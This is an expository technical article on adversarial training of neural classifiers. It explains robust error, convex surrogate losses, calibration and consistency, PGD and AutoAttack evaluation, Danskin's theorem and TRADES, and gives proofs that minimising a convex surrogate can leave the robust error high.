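# Convex surrogate losses in adversarial training, and whether minimising them lowers the robust error

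## The robust error and the loss minimised in its place

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a digit to a scanned image or "spam" to an email. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary inputs, but someone who wants a wrong answer can usually get one by changing the input slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but only 6.4% when a simple attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

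Adversarial training, one of the most popular defences, trains a network on inputs that an attack has already altered. The goal is to reduce the robust error, which is the share of examples that some slight change can make the network mislabel. The algorithm instead minimises a convex surrogate for this error. Whether minimising the surrogate also lowers the robust error is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

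### Margins, errors and surrogate losses

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1. The classifier gives each input x a real-valued score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is positive. The margin is the label times the score, α = y·f(x), so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The 0/1 loss is 1 when α ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, and its average over the data is the ordinary classification error.

Gradient-based training cannot minimise the 0/1 loss directly, because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Training therefore minimises a surrogate φ(α), usually a convex function that falls as the margin grows. Three standard surrogates are the hinge loss of support vector machines, the logistic loss of logistic regression, and the exponential loss of the boosting algorithm AdaBoost.

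| Loss | Formula | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 1 if α ≤ 0, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−α)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With two classes, it is the logistic loss, where f(x) is the difference between the two class scores.

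Now add an adversary who may move x to any point x′ within a distance ε. The distance depends on a choice of norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice for images, ε caps the change to each pixel separately; in the ℓ2 norm it caps the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. The robust error counts an example as a mistake if any allowed x′ gets the wrong label:

robust error of f = average over (x, y) of the maximum, over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, of 1{y·f(x′) ≤ 0}

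The adversarial surrogate risk has the same form, with φ in place of the 0/1 loss:

adversarial surrogate risk of f = average over (x, y) of the maximum, over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, of φ(y·f(x′))

These maxima are strictly suprema, since no single x′ need attain them. For a decreasing φ, the largest loss within the radius is the loss at the smallest margin. For example, suppose an input with label +1 has score 0.8, and its lowest score within ε is −0.3. Its ordinary 0/1 loss is 0 and its hinge loss is 0.2. The adversary raises these to 1 and 1.3.

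### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the worst-case loss on each example, and the outer problem is to choose the weights that minimise the average of those losses.

1. Search for a bad perturbation. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within ε of x, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back inside the allowed region if the step went outside it, and repeats. For the digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of size 2 at ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.
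2. Compute the loss at the perturbed input the search ended on.
3. Update the weights by a gradient step on that loss, as if the perturbed input were an ordinary training example.

The update in step 3 may not lower the worst-case loss, since changing the weights can also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem addresses this problem when the loss is continuously differentiable and the worst perturbation is found exactly. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, but in their runs the loss on perturbed training examples still fell steadily.

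The loss φ is convex as a function of the margin, but a network's score is a complicated function of its weights and its input, so neither the search in step 1 nor the minimisation in step 3 is a convex problem.

### Consistency and calibration without an adversary

Without an adversary, a surrogate loss is called consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose excess surrogate risk goes to zero also has excess classification error going to zero. The excess is the amount above the lowest attainable value.

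The proof works one input at a time. Let η(x) be the probability that the label is +1 given the input x. It need not be 0 or 1, since some inputs are ambiguous. If the classifier gives such an input the score α, its expected loss there is the conditional risk

C(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α)

A loss is calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, any score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher conditional risk than the best score. Take the exponential loss with η = 0.7. The best score is ½·log(0.7/0.3), about 0.42, and its conditional risk is about 0.92. Every score of zero or below has a conditional risk of at least 1. Getting the majority label wrong therefore adds at least 0.08 to the conditional risk, so a classifier cannot keep making this error as its surrogate risk approaches the minimum.

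Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that calibration and consistency are equivalent in this setting, and that a convex φ has both properties exactly when it is differentiable at 0 with φ′(0) < 0. The slope of C(η, α) at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above 1/2 and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so raising the score slightly above zero lowers the risk. Because C is convex in α, every negative score has a higher risk than a score of zero. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all satisfy the condition.

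Differentiability at zero matters even when a loss is convex and strictly decreasing. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0, which is convex and strictly decreasing but has a kink at zero. For any η between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimises its conditional risk is exactly 0, which does not show which label is more likely.

Their theorem also bounds the excess error in terms of the excess surrogate risk. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk. The guarantee is weaker for the exponential loss. If the excess error is θ, the excess surrogate risk is at least 1 − √(1 − θ²), so an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 still allows an excess error of about 0.20.

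### Why the argument fails with an adversary

All of this relies on being able to choose the score at each input separately. The overall surrogate risk is the average of C(η(x), f(x)), so the best classifier is just the one that picks the best score at every x. An adversary removes that freedom. As Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, point out, the adversarial loss at x depends on the classifier's values throughout a neighbourhood of x. If the label is +1, the adversary looks for the lowest score nearby; if it is −1, for the highest. The conditional risk at x becomes

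η·φ(lowest score within ε) + (1 − η)·φ(−highest score within ε)

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a single input x considered in isolation, the lowest attainable conditional risk is the same with and without the adversary, because a classifier can hold its score constant over the whole neighbourhood of x. But neighbourhoods overlap, and different inputs may need different constants in the overlap, so one classifier may not attain the lowest risk at every input.

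Suppose two equally common inputs lie on a line, one at 0 with label −1 and one at 1 with label +1, and let ε = 0.6. Since η is 0 at the first input and 1 at the second, the ordinary error can be zero. But the adversary can move either input to 0.5, and whatever label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of them. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 1/2. The best conditional risk for each input on its own is still zero, so averaging these pointwise minima gives zero, which no classifier can attain.

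Calibration is still necessary for consistency here, because consistency must hold for every distribution, including one concentrated on a single input. But calibration no longer guarantees consistency. In Steinwart's theory, calibration implies consistency under an extra condition, minimisability, but Awasthi and colleagues note that this condition does not hold in general with an adversary.

They also use a version of the definition that is closer to practice, where training searches within some class H, such as linear models or networks of a fixed architecture. A loss is H-consistent if it is consistent when the sequence contains only classifiers from H and the minimum that the sequence has to approach is also taken over H.

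Small choices in these definitions matter. For example, a score of exactly zero can count as a mistake for both labels or as a prediction of one of them, and Meunier and colleagues warn that this choice may lead to inaccurate results. Published papers in this area have contradicted one another.

### Measuring the robust error

Counting a classifier's mistakes on a test set gives an easy estimate of its ordinary error. The robust error is harder to estimate because the maximum over x′ ranges over infinitely many points and the score is not concave in x′. In practice, researchers compute lower and upper bounds on the robust error.

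Attacks give a lower bound. When an attack finds a perturbation that changes the label, that example certainly counts towards the robust error; when it finds nothing, a better attack might have succeeded. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Against 7 steps of PGD it classified 50.0% of test images correctly, and against 20 steps 45.8%. Nothing about the network had changed, only the bound: the robust error was at least 50.0%, and then at least 54.2%. (Papers usually report robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust error, so an attack gives an upper bound on that.)

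A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction on a particular example. Attacks give a lower bound on the robust error, and the share of examples without a certificate for the correct label gives an upper bound. If an attack breaks 45% of the examples and certificates cover 40%, the robust error is between 45% and 60%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, judged that defences with certificates were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large ε.

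Most reported figures therefore come from attacks, and weak attacks overstate robustness. Croce and Hein traced some of the weakness of PGD to the surrogate loss it uses. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to zero. The search then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this condition without changing any predictions, so a network can appear robust only because of the scale of its outputs. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on this scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Across 43 models, replacing cross-entropy with DLR in the same improved version of PGD lowered the average measured robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%.

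Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed package called AutoAttack. Two are improved versions of PGD, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of the DLR loss. The third, FAB, also has full access to the network. The fourth, Square Attack, treats the network as a black box and needs no gradients, so it is useful where gradients are uninformative. Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. AutoAttack has since become a standard test. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein claim only that AutoAttack should be the minimal test for a new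 defence, and the error it measures is still a lower bound on the robust error.

### Two readings of the question

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) raised the question in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. Others had proposed convex surrogates for the adversarial 0/1 loss to make the optimisation tractable. Bao and colleagues asked which surrogates are calibrated with respect to that loss, "meaning that minimization of the former implies minimization of the latter". (They later issued a corrigendum, because the paper had used the wrong definition of calibration; the main results survived with minor changes.)

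Taken literally, the question is whether minimising the adversarial surrogate risk also minimises the robust error. A loss is adversarially consistent if this holds on every data distribution. As Frank (2025) recounts in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, no convex loss is adversarially consistent, though minimising one may still minimise the robust error on a particular distribution.

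Someone training a network may care more about improvement, meaning whether lowering the surrogate also lowers the robust error, than about optimality. Training that cuts the robust error from 90% to 40% is well worth doing, even if 30% is attainable on that data. On the digits, adversarial training raised accuracy against the simple one-step attack from 6.4% to 95.6%, and accuracy was still 89.3% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. These results are good evidence of improvement but little evidence about optimality, because computing the lowest attainable robust error requires η(x) and the distribution of the inputs, which nobody knows for real images.

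## Reasons given for training on a convex loss

The usual reason for training on a surrogate is that nobody knows how to minimise the robust error directly. Its gradient, like that of the ordinary error, is zero almost everywhere. Search methods that don't use the gradient are possible, but for many classes of classifier probably none is efficient.

### Hardness

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in a large class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. For the ordinary 0/1 loss, Bao and colleagues cite a 2012 hardness result by Feldman and colleagues for linear classifiers. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state that minimising the robust version of this loss is NP-hard in general, even at ε = 0. Awasthi and colleagues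 state that minimising the robust error is NP-hard for most classes of classifier.

The robust error can be minimised directly for some classes of classifiers, such as those on a line that predict +1 above a threshold and −1 below it. The adversary cannot cause an error on an example at x with label +1 if the threshold is below x − ε, or on one with label −1 if the threshold is above x + ε. With n training examples, the robust error can change at only n points, so trying one threshold in each of the n + 1 gaps finds the minimum.

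For linear classifiers in many dimensions, minimising the robust error is no easier than minimising the ordinary error. If we take a training set on which the ordinary error is hard to minimise and multiply every input by a large enough constant, the best linear classifier has all its correctly classified examples further than ε from its boundary. The lowest robust error on the scaled data therefore equals the lowest ordinary error on the original data, so any method that could find the first could find the second.

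The hardness of minimising robust error is a good reason to minimise a surrogate instead, but it also limits what the surrogate can achieve. If an efficient algorithm minimised a convex surrogate over linear classifiers and always found one with the lowest robust error, it would solve an NP-hard problem. So unless P = NP, minimising any surrogate that is easy to minimise over linear classifiers must, on some training sets, give a classifier with higher robust error than the best linear one. This is true even without an adversary. It does not contradict the consistency theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, because that theorem allows all classifiers, not only linear ones.

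### Convexity in the linear case

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum. The adversarial surrogate risk is convex for linear models.

Let f(x) = w·x, and let the adversary add a perturbation δ to x. The margin becomes

y·w·(x + δ) = y·w·x + y·w·δ

and the adversary controls only the last term. The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. Since the allowed perturbations are symmetric around zero, the sign of y makes no difference, and the lowest value of y·w·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is −ε times the dual norm. Writing ‖w‖ for the dual norm from here on,

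worst margin = y·w·x − ε‖w‖

adversarial loss = φ(y·w·x − ε‖w‖)

The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the adversary is limited in the ℓ∞ norm, ‖w‖ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The adversarial loss is convex in w. For any fixed δ, φ(y·w·(x + δ)) is a convex function of an expression that is linear in w, so it is convex in w. The adversarial loss on each example is the maximum of these functions over δ, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The average over the training set is also convex, because it is an average of convex functions.

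For example, suppose w = (3, 4), the input x = (0, 0.1) has label +1, and the adversary can move the input by up to ε = 0.1 in the Euclidean norm. The clean margin is 0.4 and ‖w‖ = 5, so the worst margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The adversary reaches it by moving the input 0.1 in the direction opposite to w, to (−0.06, 0.02). The logistic loss rises from 0.513 to 0.744, and the prediction becomes wrong. If the adversary could instead change each coordinate by up to 0.1, the ℓ1 norm of w, 3 + 4 = 7, would replace the Euclidean norm. The worst margin would then be 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, and the loss would be 0.854.

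The robust 0/1 loss depends only on the input's distance from the boundary, here 0.4/5 = 0.08. Halving w does not change the classifier or its robust error, but it lowers the adversarial logistic loss from 0.744 to 0.718. Bao and colleagues rule out such rescaling by considering only vectors w of length one. The robust 0/1 loss is then 1 when the clean margin is at most ε and 0 otherwise. This simplifies the theory, but the vectors of length one do not form a convex set, so training under that restriction is no longer a convex problem.

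The penalty ε‖w‖ resembles the regularisation in a support vector machine, which minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this machine does solve a robust training problem, but with a different adversary. Theirs has one budget c for the whole training set: the sizes of all the perturbations must sum to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training set, the largest total hinge loss that this adversary can cause is

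total hinge loss on the clean data + c‖w‖

For any w, some example has a negative margin and so lies on the sloping part of the hinge loss. Using the whole budget on that example adds exactly c‖w‖ to the loss. Splitting the budget across examples cannot add more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls.

In adversarial training the adversary has a separate budget of ε for each example. The penalty then sits inside each hinge, as max(0, 1 − y·w·x + ε‖w‖), and matters only for examples whose clean margin is below 1 + ε‖w‖. With the weights above, an example with clean margin 0.4 incurs the full extra loss of 0.5, and one with clean margin 2 incurs none. Xu and colleagues thought this kind of adversary overly conservative, because it can perturb every example in the worst way at once. (Bao and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, describe the theorem as if it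 used a separate ball around each input. The theorem itself uses the shared budget.)

Convexity also makes linear models easier to analyse. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues derive an exact description of the linear classifier that adversarial training produces as the dimension and the number of examples grow in a fixed ratio. Their result covers convex, non-increasing losses.

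The argument for convexity does not apply to a deep network as a whole, because the network's score is not linear in its weights. If we freeze every layer except the last, the score at each perturbed input is linear in the remaining weights, so the adversarial loss is convex in them, although finding the worst perturbation may still be hard.

A convex loss that slopes downward at a margin of zero slopes downward at least as steeply at every negative margin, so examples that the network gets badly wrong still influence training. The logistic loss has a slope of −0.5 at a margin of 0 and about −0.99 at −5. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^α), which is bounded and not convex, has a slope of only about −0.007 at −5, so such an example would hardly affect the next update. This difference probably matters most early in training, when the adversary can make the network misclassify almost every example.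 It is a reason to expect faster progress from a convex loss, but it does not guarantee that training will reach any particular minimum.

### The surrogate as an upper bound

Being easy to minimise does not connect a surrogate to the robust error. The simplest connection is an inequality, which holds whenever φ is non-negative and non-increasing and φ(0) > 0:

robust error ≤ adversarial surrogate risk / φ(0)

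The proof takes two lines.

1. If α ≤ 0, then φ(α)/φ(0) ≥ 1, and if α > 0, then φ(α)/φ(0) ≥ 0; so 1{α ≤ 0} ≤ φ(α)/φ(0) for every α.
2. Set α = y·f(x′), take the maximum of both sides over x′ within ε of x, and average over the examples.

For the logistic loss, φ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693, so an adversarial logistic loss of 0.1 means the robust error is at most 0.1/0.693, or 14.4%. A loss above 0.693 gives a bound above 100%, which is uninformative.

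No smaller bound is possible in general. If 14.4% of the examples have a worst margin of zero and the rest have very large positive margins, the adversarial logistic loss is about 0.1 and the robust error is 14.4%. But the bound can be very loose. If 5% of the examples have a worst margin of −10 and the rest have very large positive margins, the robust error is only 5%, but the adversarial logistic loss is about 0.5, which gives a bound of 72%. A low surrogate risk is therefore good evidence of a low robust error, but a high surrogate risk is weak evidence of a high robust error.

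Mądry and colleagues rely on this connection when they argue that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network. This is true for a single example if its loss is below 0.693. A small average loss limits the share of examples that an attack can break. The guarantee also requires the true maximum of the loss over x′. PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so an average loss of 0.1 under PGD does not prove that the robust error is at most 14.4%. That would require an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

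The inequality holds for cross-entropy with any number of classes, because a network that mislabels an input gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss there is at least 0.693. But with ten equally common classes, a network that gives every class a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 2.30, and the bound only becomes informative once the loss falls below 0.693. The inequality also gives a lower bound on the loss. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of at least 54.2%, so its adversarial cross-entropy on those test images must have been at least 0.38, whatever attack was used to measure it.

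Mądry and colleagues warn that solving the training problem is not enough, because the minimum loss must also be small. When they trained low-capacity networks against PGD, the networks predicted one fixed class for every input, although the same networks could learn to classify unperturbed images accurately. The bound shows that a trained classifier has the lowest possible robust error only if training can reduce the surrogate loss to zero. If the lowest attainable adversarial logistic loss on some data is 0.5, the bound guarantees only that a classifier attaining it has a robust error of at most 72%.

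### The same worst input

Since a decreasing loss is largest where the margin is smallest, the worst input for the surrogate is, with two classes, also a worst input for the error. If any allowed perturbation makes the margin zero or negative, the one with the smallest margin does. An exact search for the highest hinge, logistic or exponential loss therefore never misses a mistake that a search for mistakes would have found. (The hinge loss is flat above 1, so several inputs can tie for the highest loss, but only when none of them is a mistake.)

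PGD is not an exact search, but with two classes it also depends little on the choice of φ. The gradient of φ(y·f(x′)) with respect to x′ is φ′ times the gradient of the margin, so every decreasing loss gives the same direction wherever φ′ is not zero. Mądry and colleagues use only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so the step is the same too. The loss affects the search only where φ′ is zero or so small that the computer rounds it to zero. With more than two classes, the inputs that maximise cross-entropy can differ from those that maximise the error, which is one motivation for *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023).

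For a given classifier, the same perturbation is worst under both objectives, but the two objectives can rank classifiers differently. Suppose that with classifier A, nine examples out of ten have a worst margin of 1 and the tenth has a worst margin of −10, while with classifier B every example has a worst margin of −0.1. The robust error is 10% for A and 100% for B, but the adversarial logistic loss is 1.28 for A and only 0.74 for B, so minimising the loss over these two classifiers selects B. Surrogates can also misrank classifiers in this way without an adversary. This is compatible with consistency, which concerns only sequences of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum.

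### The gradient at the worst input

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify taking the gradient step at the perturbed input. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one example with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let G(θ) be its maximum over δ. The theorem has three conditions:

- the set of allowed perturbations is compact, as the ball of radius ε is;
- g is differentiable in θ for every δ;
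- that gradient is continuous in θ and δ together.

Under these conditions G has a slope in every direction h, equal to the largest value of h·∇g(θ, δ) over the worst perturbations δ, with the gradient taken in θ. If there is only one worst perturbation, G is differentiable, and its gradient is the gradient of g at that perturbation. A small change in θ may move the worst perturbation, but to first order that movement does not affect the loss.

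Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary that if several perturbations tie for worst, stepping against the gradient at any one of them still lowers G, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves this with a counterexample. Cevher, one of the paper's authors, gives a very small counterexample in his lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with a single weight θ and δ between −1 and 1, so that G(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a worst perturbation. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, so the corollary implies that lowering θ lowers G, but lowering θ from 0 raises |θ|.

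In that example θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction could have lowered the loss. The corollary can also fail when such a direction exists. Suppose a model has two weights and two perturbations tie for worst, with loss gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step of −t(2, 1) lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 5t but raises it at the second by t, so the worst-case loss rises by t. A step of t(0, −1) would have lowered both losses. The corollary's proof shows that G rises along the gradient and infers that it falls in the opposite direction, which does not follow at a kink.

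For linear models the problem is harmless. The convex form of Danskin's theorem, which appears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), requires g to be convex in the weights and continuous in the perturbation, and the set of perturbations to be compact. Under these conditions, the subgradients of G at θ, which are the slopes of the planes that touch G at θ and never rise above it, are the gradients of g at all the worst perturbations and all weighted averages of those gradients. The gradient at any single worst perturbation is therefore a subgradient. Subgradient descent with suitably shrinking steps approaches the minimum of a convex function, even though individual steps may increase the function's value.

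Deep networks do not meet the conditions of either version of the theorem. Common layers have kinks, and the loss is not convex in the weights. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks have measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one. They also argue that when PGD finds only a local maximum, the theorem applies to a weaker adversary who can choose only perturbations near it, so the step at least makes progress against the perturbation found. This argument is reasonable for a single step, but the weaker adversary may differ at each step, and progress against one is not guaranteed to carry over to the next.

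An inexact search can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a valid subgradient requires an optimal perturbation, and gives a case in which the gradient at a suboptimal perturbation is zero, so gradient descent cannot proceed.

Ties matter in practice. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image and found local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. They considered this encouraging because it suggests that PGD rarely misses a much worse perturbation. It also means that many different perturbations are nearly tied for worst. Exact ties may be rare, but a near tie can cause the same problem when steps have finite size.

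*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, but reports that adversarial training still gives good robustness in practice. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction that takes several perturbations into account, and on CIFAR-10 robustness rose faster with it early in training. But for networks with the usual components (ReLU units and batch normalisation), ordinary PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. The best evidence for the usual gradient step is therefore experimental. Even a theorem that fully covered this step would show only that it lowers the surrogate.

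### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different objective, called TRADES, and proved a bound that mentions the robust error explicitly. They start by splitting the robust error in two:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. TRADES has a surrogate for each part. Where Mądry and colleagues minimise the adversarial surrogate risk, TRADES minimises

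average of [ φ(y·f(x)) + the maximum, over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

The first term is the ordinary surrogate loss on the clean input. The second does not use the label and is large when some nearby x′ has a score of the opposite sign to f(x), so it penalises boundaries that pass close to the data. λ > 0 controls the balance between the terms. For multiclass problems, Zhang and colleagues replace both terms with cross-entropy and move 1/λ outside the second as a weight.

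The bound is

robust error of f − lowest ordinary error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess surrogate risk of f) + average of the maximum of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

The surrogate risk on the right is measured without an adversary, and ψ is the function that relates excess error to excess surrogate risk in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. The bound requires φ to be non-negative and calibrated in the ordinary sense, with φ(0) ≥ 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore use base-2 logarithms for the logistic loss, which makes φ(0) = 1. The proof bounds the ordinary error and the boundary error separately. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the excess ordinary error. For the boundary error, if a correctly classified x is within ε of the boundary, some x′ gives f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0, and the loss there is at least φ(0) ≥ 1, so the last term is at least as large as the boundary error.

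However, the left-hand side compares the robust error with the lowest ordinary error, not the lowest robust error. In an example that Zhang and colleagues use for another purpose, the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has an ordinary error of zero and a robust error of 100%. One that always predicts +1 has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The left-hand side is therefore at least 0.5 for every classifier, and so is the right-hand side. If training brings the right-hand side down to 0.8, the robust error could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, and the theorem does not show that further training would bring it down to 50%.

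If the lowest robust error equals the lowest ordinary error, and training drives the right-hand side to zero, the robust error converges to its minimum. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight, meaning that for any value of the left-hand side, some distribution, classifier and λ make the two sides almost equal. So no better bound of the same form can hold for all distributions, but the two sides may still be far apart on a particular dataset, and may not get closer during training.

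They measured both sides of the bound on one dataset, using a small network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 3s, trained with the hinge loss at ε = 0.1. The difference was between 0.0059 and 0.0068 for the four values of λ they tried, which they describe as very small. But the robust error, measured with PGD, was only 0.6% to 0.7%, so the bound was about twice the quantity it bounds. The task is also easy, with an ordinary error of about zero, so the result tells us little about harder data.

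The TRADES training objective departs from the theorem by leaving out ψ⁻¹ and treating λ as a setting to tune, although the bound holds for every λ. In the striped example, according to Zhang and colleagues, the solution approaches the classifier that follows the stripes as λ grows and the constant classifier as λ shrinks. Whether training finds the lowest robust error there therefore depends on λ, which the theorem does not specify. TRADES also loses the convexity of the linear case. With one weight, f(x) = wx, and an unperturbed input x = 1, the second term with the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − w²/λ), which peaks at w = 0 and so is not convex.

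### What depends on convexity

The hardness results, the convexity of the linear problem and Danskin's theorem are reasons to think that training can make progress on a surrogate when it could not on the robust error. The upper bound, the shared worst input and the TRADES bound concern the robust error itself, but none of them requires a convex loss. They all hold for the ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)), which equals 1 for every negative margin and is not convex. This loss can also give a much tighter upper bound. In the case where 5% of the examples have a worst margin of −10 and the rest have enormous margins, the logistic loss gives a bound of 72% and the ρ-margin loss gives exactly 5%. The argument for convexity is therefore computational, and it is complete only for linear models.

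## Proofs that minimising a convex loss can leave the robust error high

On some data, no classifier can bring the adversarial surrogate risk near zero, so the upper bound it gives on the robust error is of little use. A classifier's surrogate risk may be arbitrarily close to the minimum even though an adversary can make it mislabel every example. The proofs below let the classifier be any function of the input, so linear models and small networks need separate arguments.

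### Two identical classes on a ball

Frank credits the standard counterexample to Meunier and colleagues. Half the examples have label +1 and half have label −1, and the inputs of both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε centred at the origin. The input carries no information about the label, so η(x) = 1/2 everywhere and every classifier has an ordinary error of 50%. If a classifier gives every input the same nonzero score, no perturbation changes its prediction, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible.

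For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let the classifier fₙ have the score 1/n at every point except the centre of the ball, where its score is −1/n. Every input in the ball is within ε of the centre, so the adversary can always succeed:

- If the label is +1, the adversary moves the input to the centre. The score there is −1/n, so the margin is −1/n.
- If the label is −1, the adversary wants a positive score, and every point except the centre has one. It can leave the input where it is, or nudge it if it starts exactly at the centre. The margin is again −1/n.

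Every example has a worst margin of −1/n, so the robust error is 100% for every n. The adversarial surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows because φ is continuous.

It remains to check that φ(0) is the minimum. The adversary can only raise the loss, so a classifier's adversarial surrogate risk is at least its ordinary surrogate risk. At an input with score α, the ordinary conditional risk is φ(α)/2 + φ(−α)/2. A convex function at the midpoint of two numbers is never above the average of its values at those numbers, and the midpoint of α and −α is zero, so

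φ(α)/2 + φ(−α)/2 ≥ φ(0)

No classifier can have a surrogate risk below φ(0). The adversarial surrogate risk of fₙ therefore approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at 100%, twice the lowest attainable value. This means that no convex loss is adversarially consistent.

With the logistic loss the numbers are:

| Classifier | Adversarial logistic loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1.313 | 100% |
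| f₁₀ | 0.744 | 100% |
| f₁₀₀ | 0.698 | 100% |
| Constant score 0.5 | 0.724 | 50% |
| Lowest attainable | 0.693 | 50% |

The surrogate loss is lower for f₁₀₀ than for the constant score of 0.5, although f₁₀₀ has twice the robust error. A test without an adversary would not reveal the problem, because the centre is a single point with probability zero and fₙ has an ordinary error of 50%, like every other classifier.

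Smooth classifiers can fail in the same way; the isolated point at the centre just makes the calculation easy. Let the score be x₁/n, where x₁ is the first coordinate of the input. Inside the ball x₁ lies between −ε and ε, and the adversary can change it by up to ε, so it can push almost every input across the boundary at x₁ = 0, and the robust error is 100%. The worst margins all lie between −2ε/n and 0, so the surrogate risk again tends to φ(0). In general, if a bounded score takes both signs within the adversary's reach of every input, dividing it by n gives a sequence whose surrogate risk tends to φ(0) while its robust error stays at 100%.

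### The role of an even chance

At an input where the two labels are equally likely, either prediction is wrong half the time. Without an adversary, the sign of the score there doesn't affect the error, so a score near zero does no harm. The same holds with an adversary if the sign is constant throughout the neighbourhood. If the sign varies, the adversary can move the input to a point where the prediction is wrong for whichever label occurs, and the error at that input doubles from 1/2 to 1. Under a convex loss, scores near zero are as good as any when the labels are equally likely, and a change of sign between such small scores barely affects the loss. Bao and colleagues give the same intuition in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, where they explain that convex losses favour predictions close to the boundary when the labels are about equally likely,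 although a robust loss ought to penalise such predictions.

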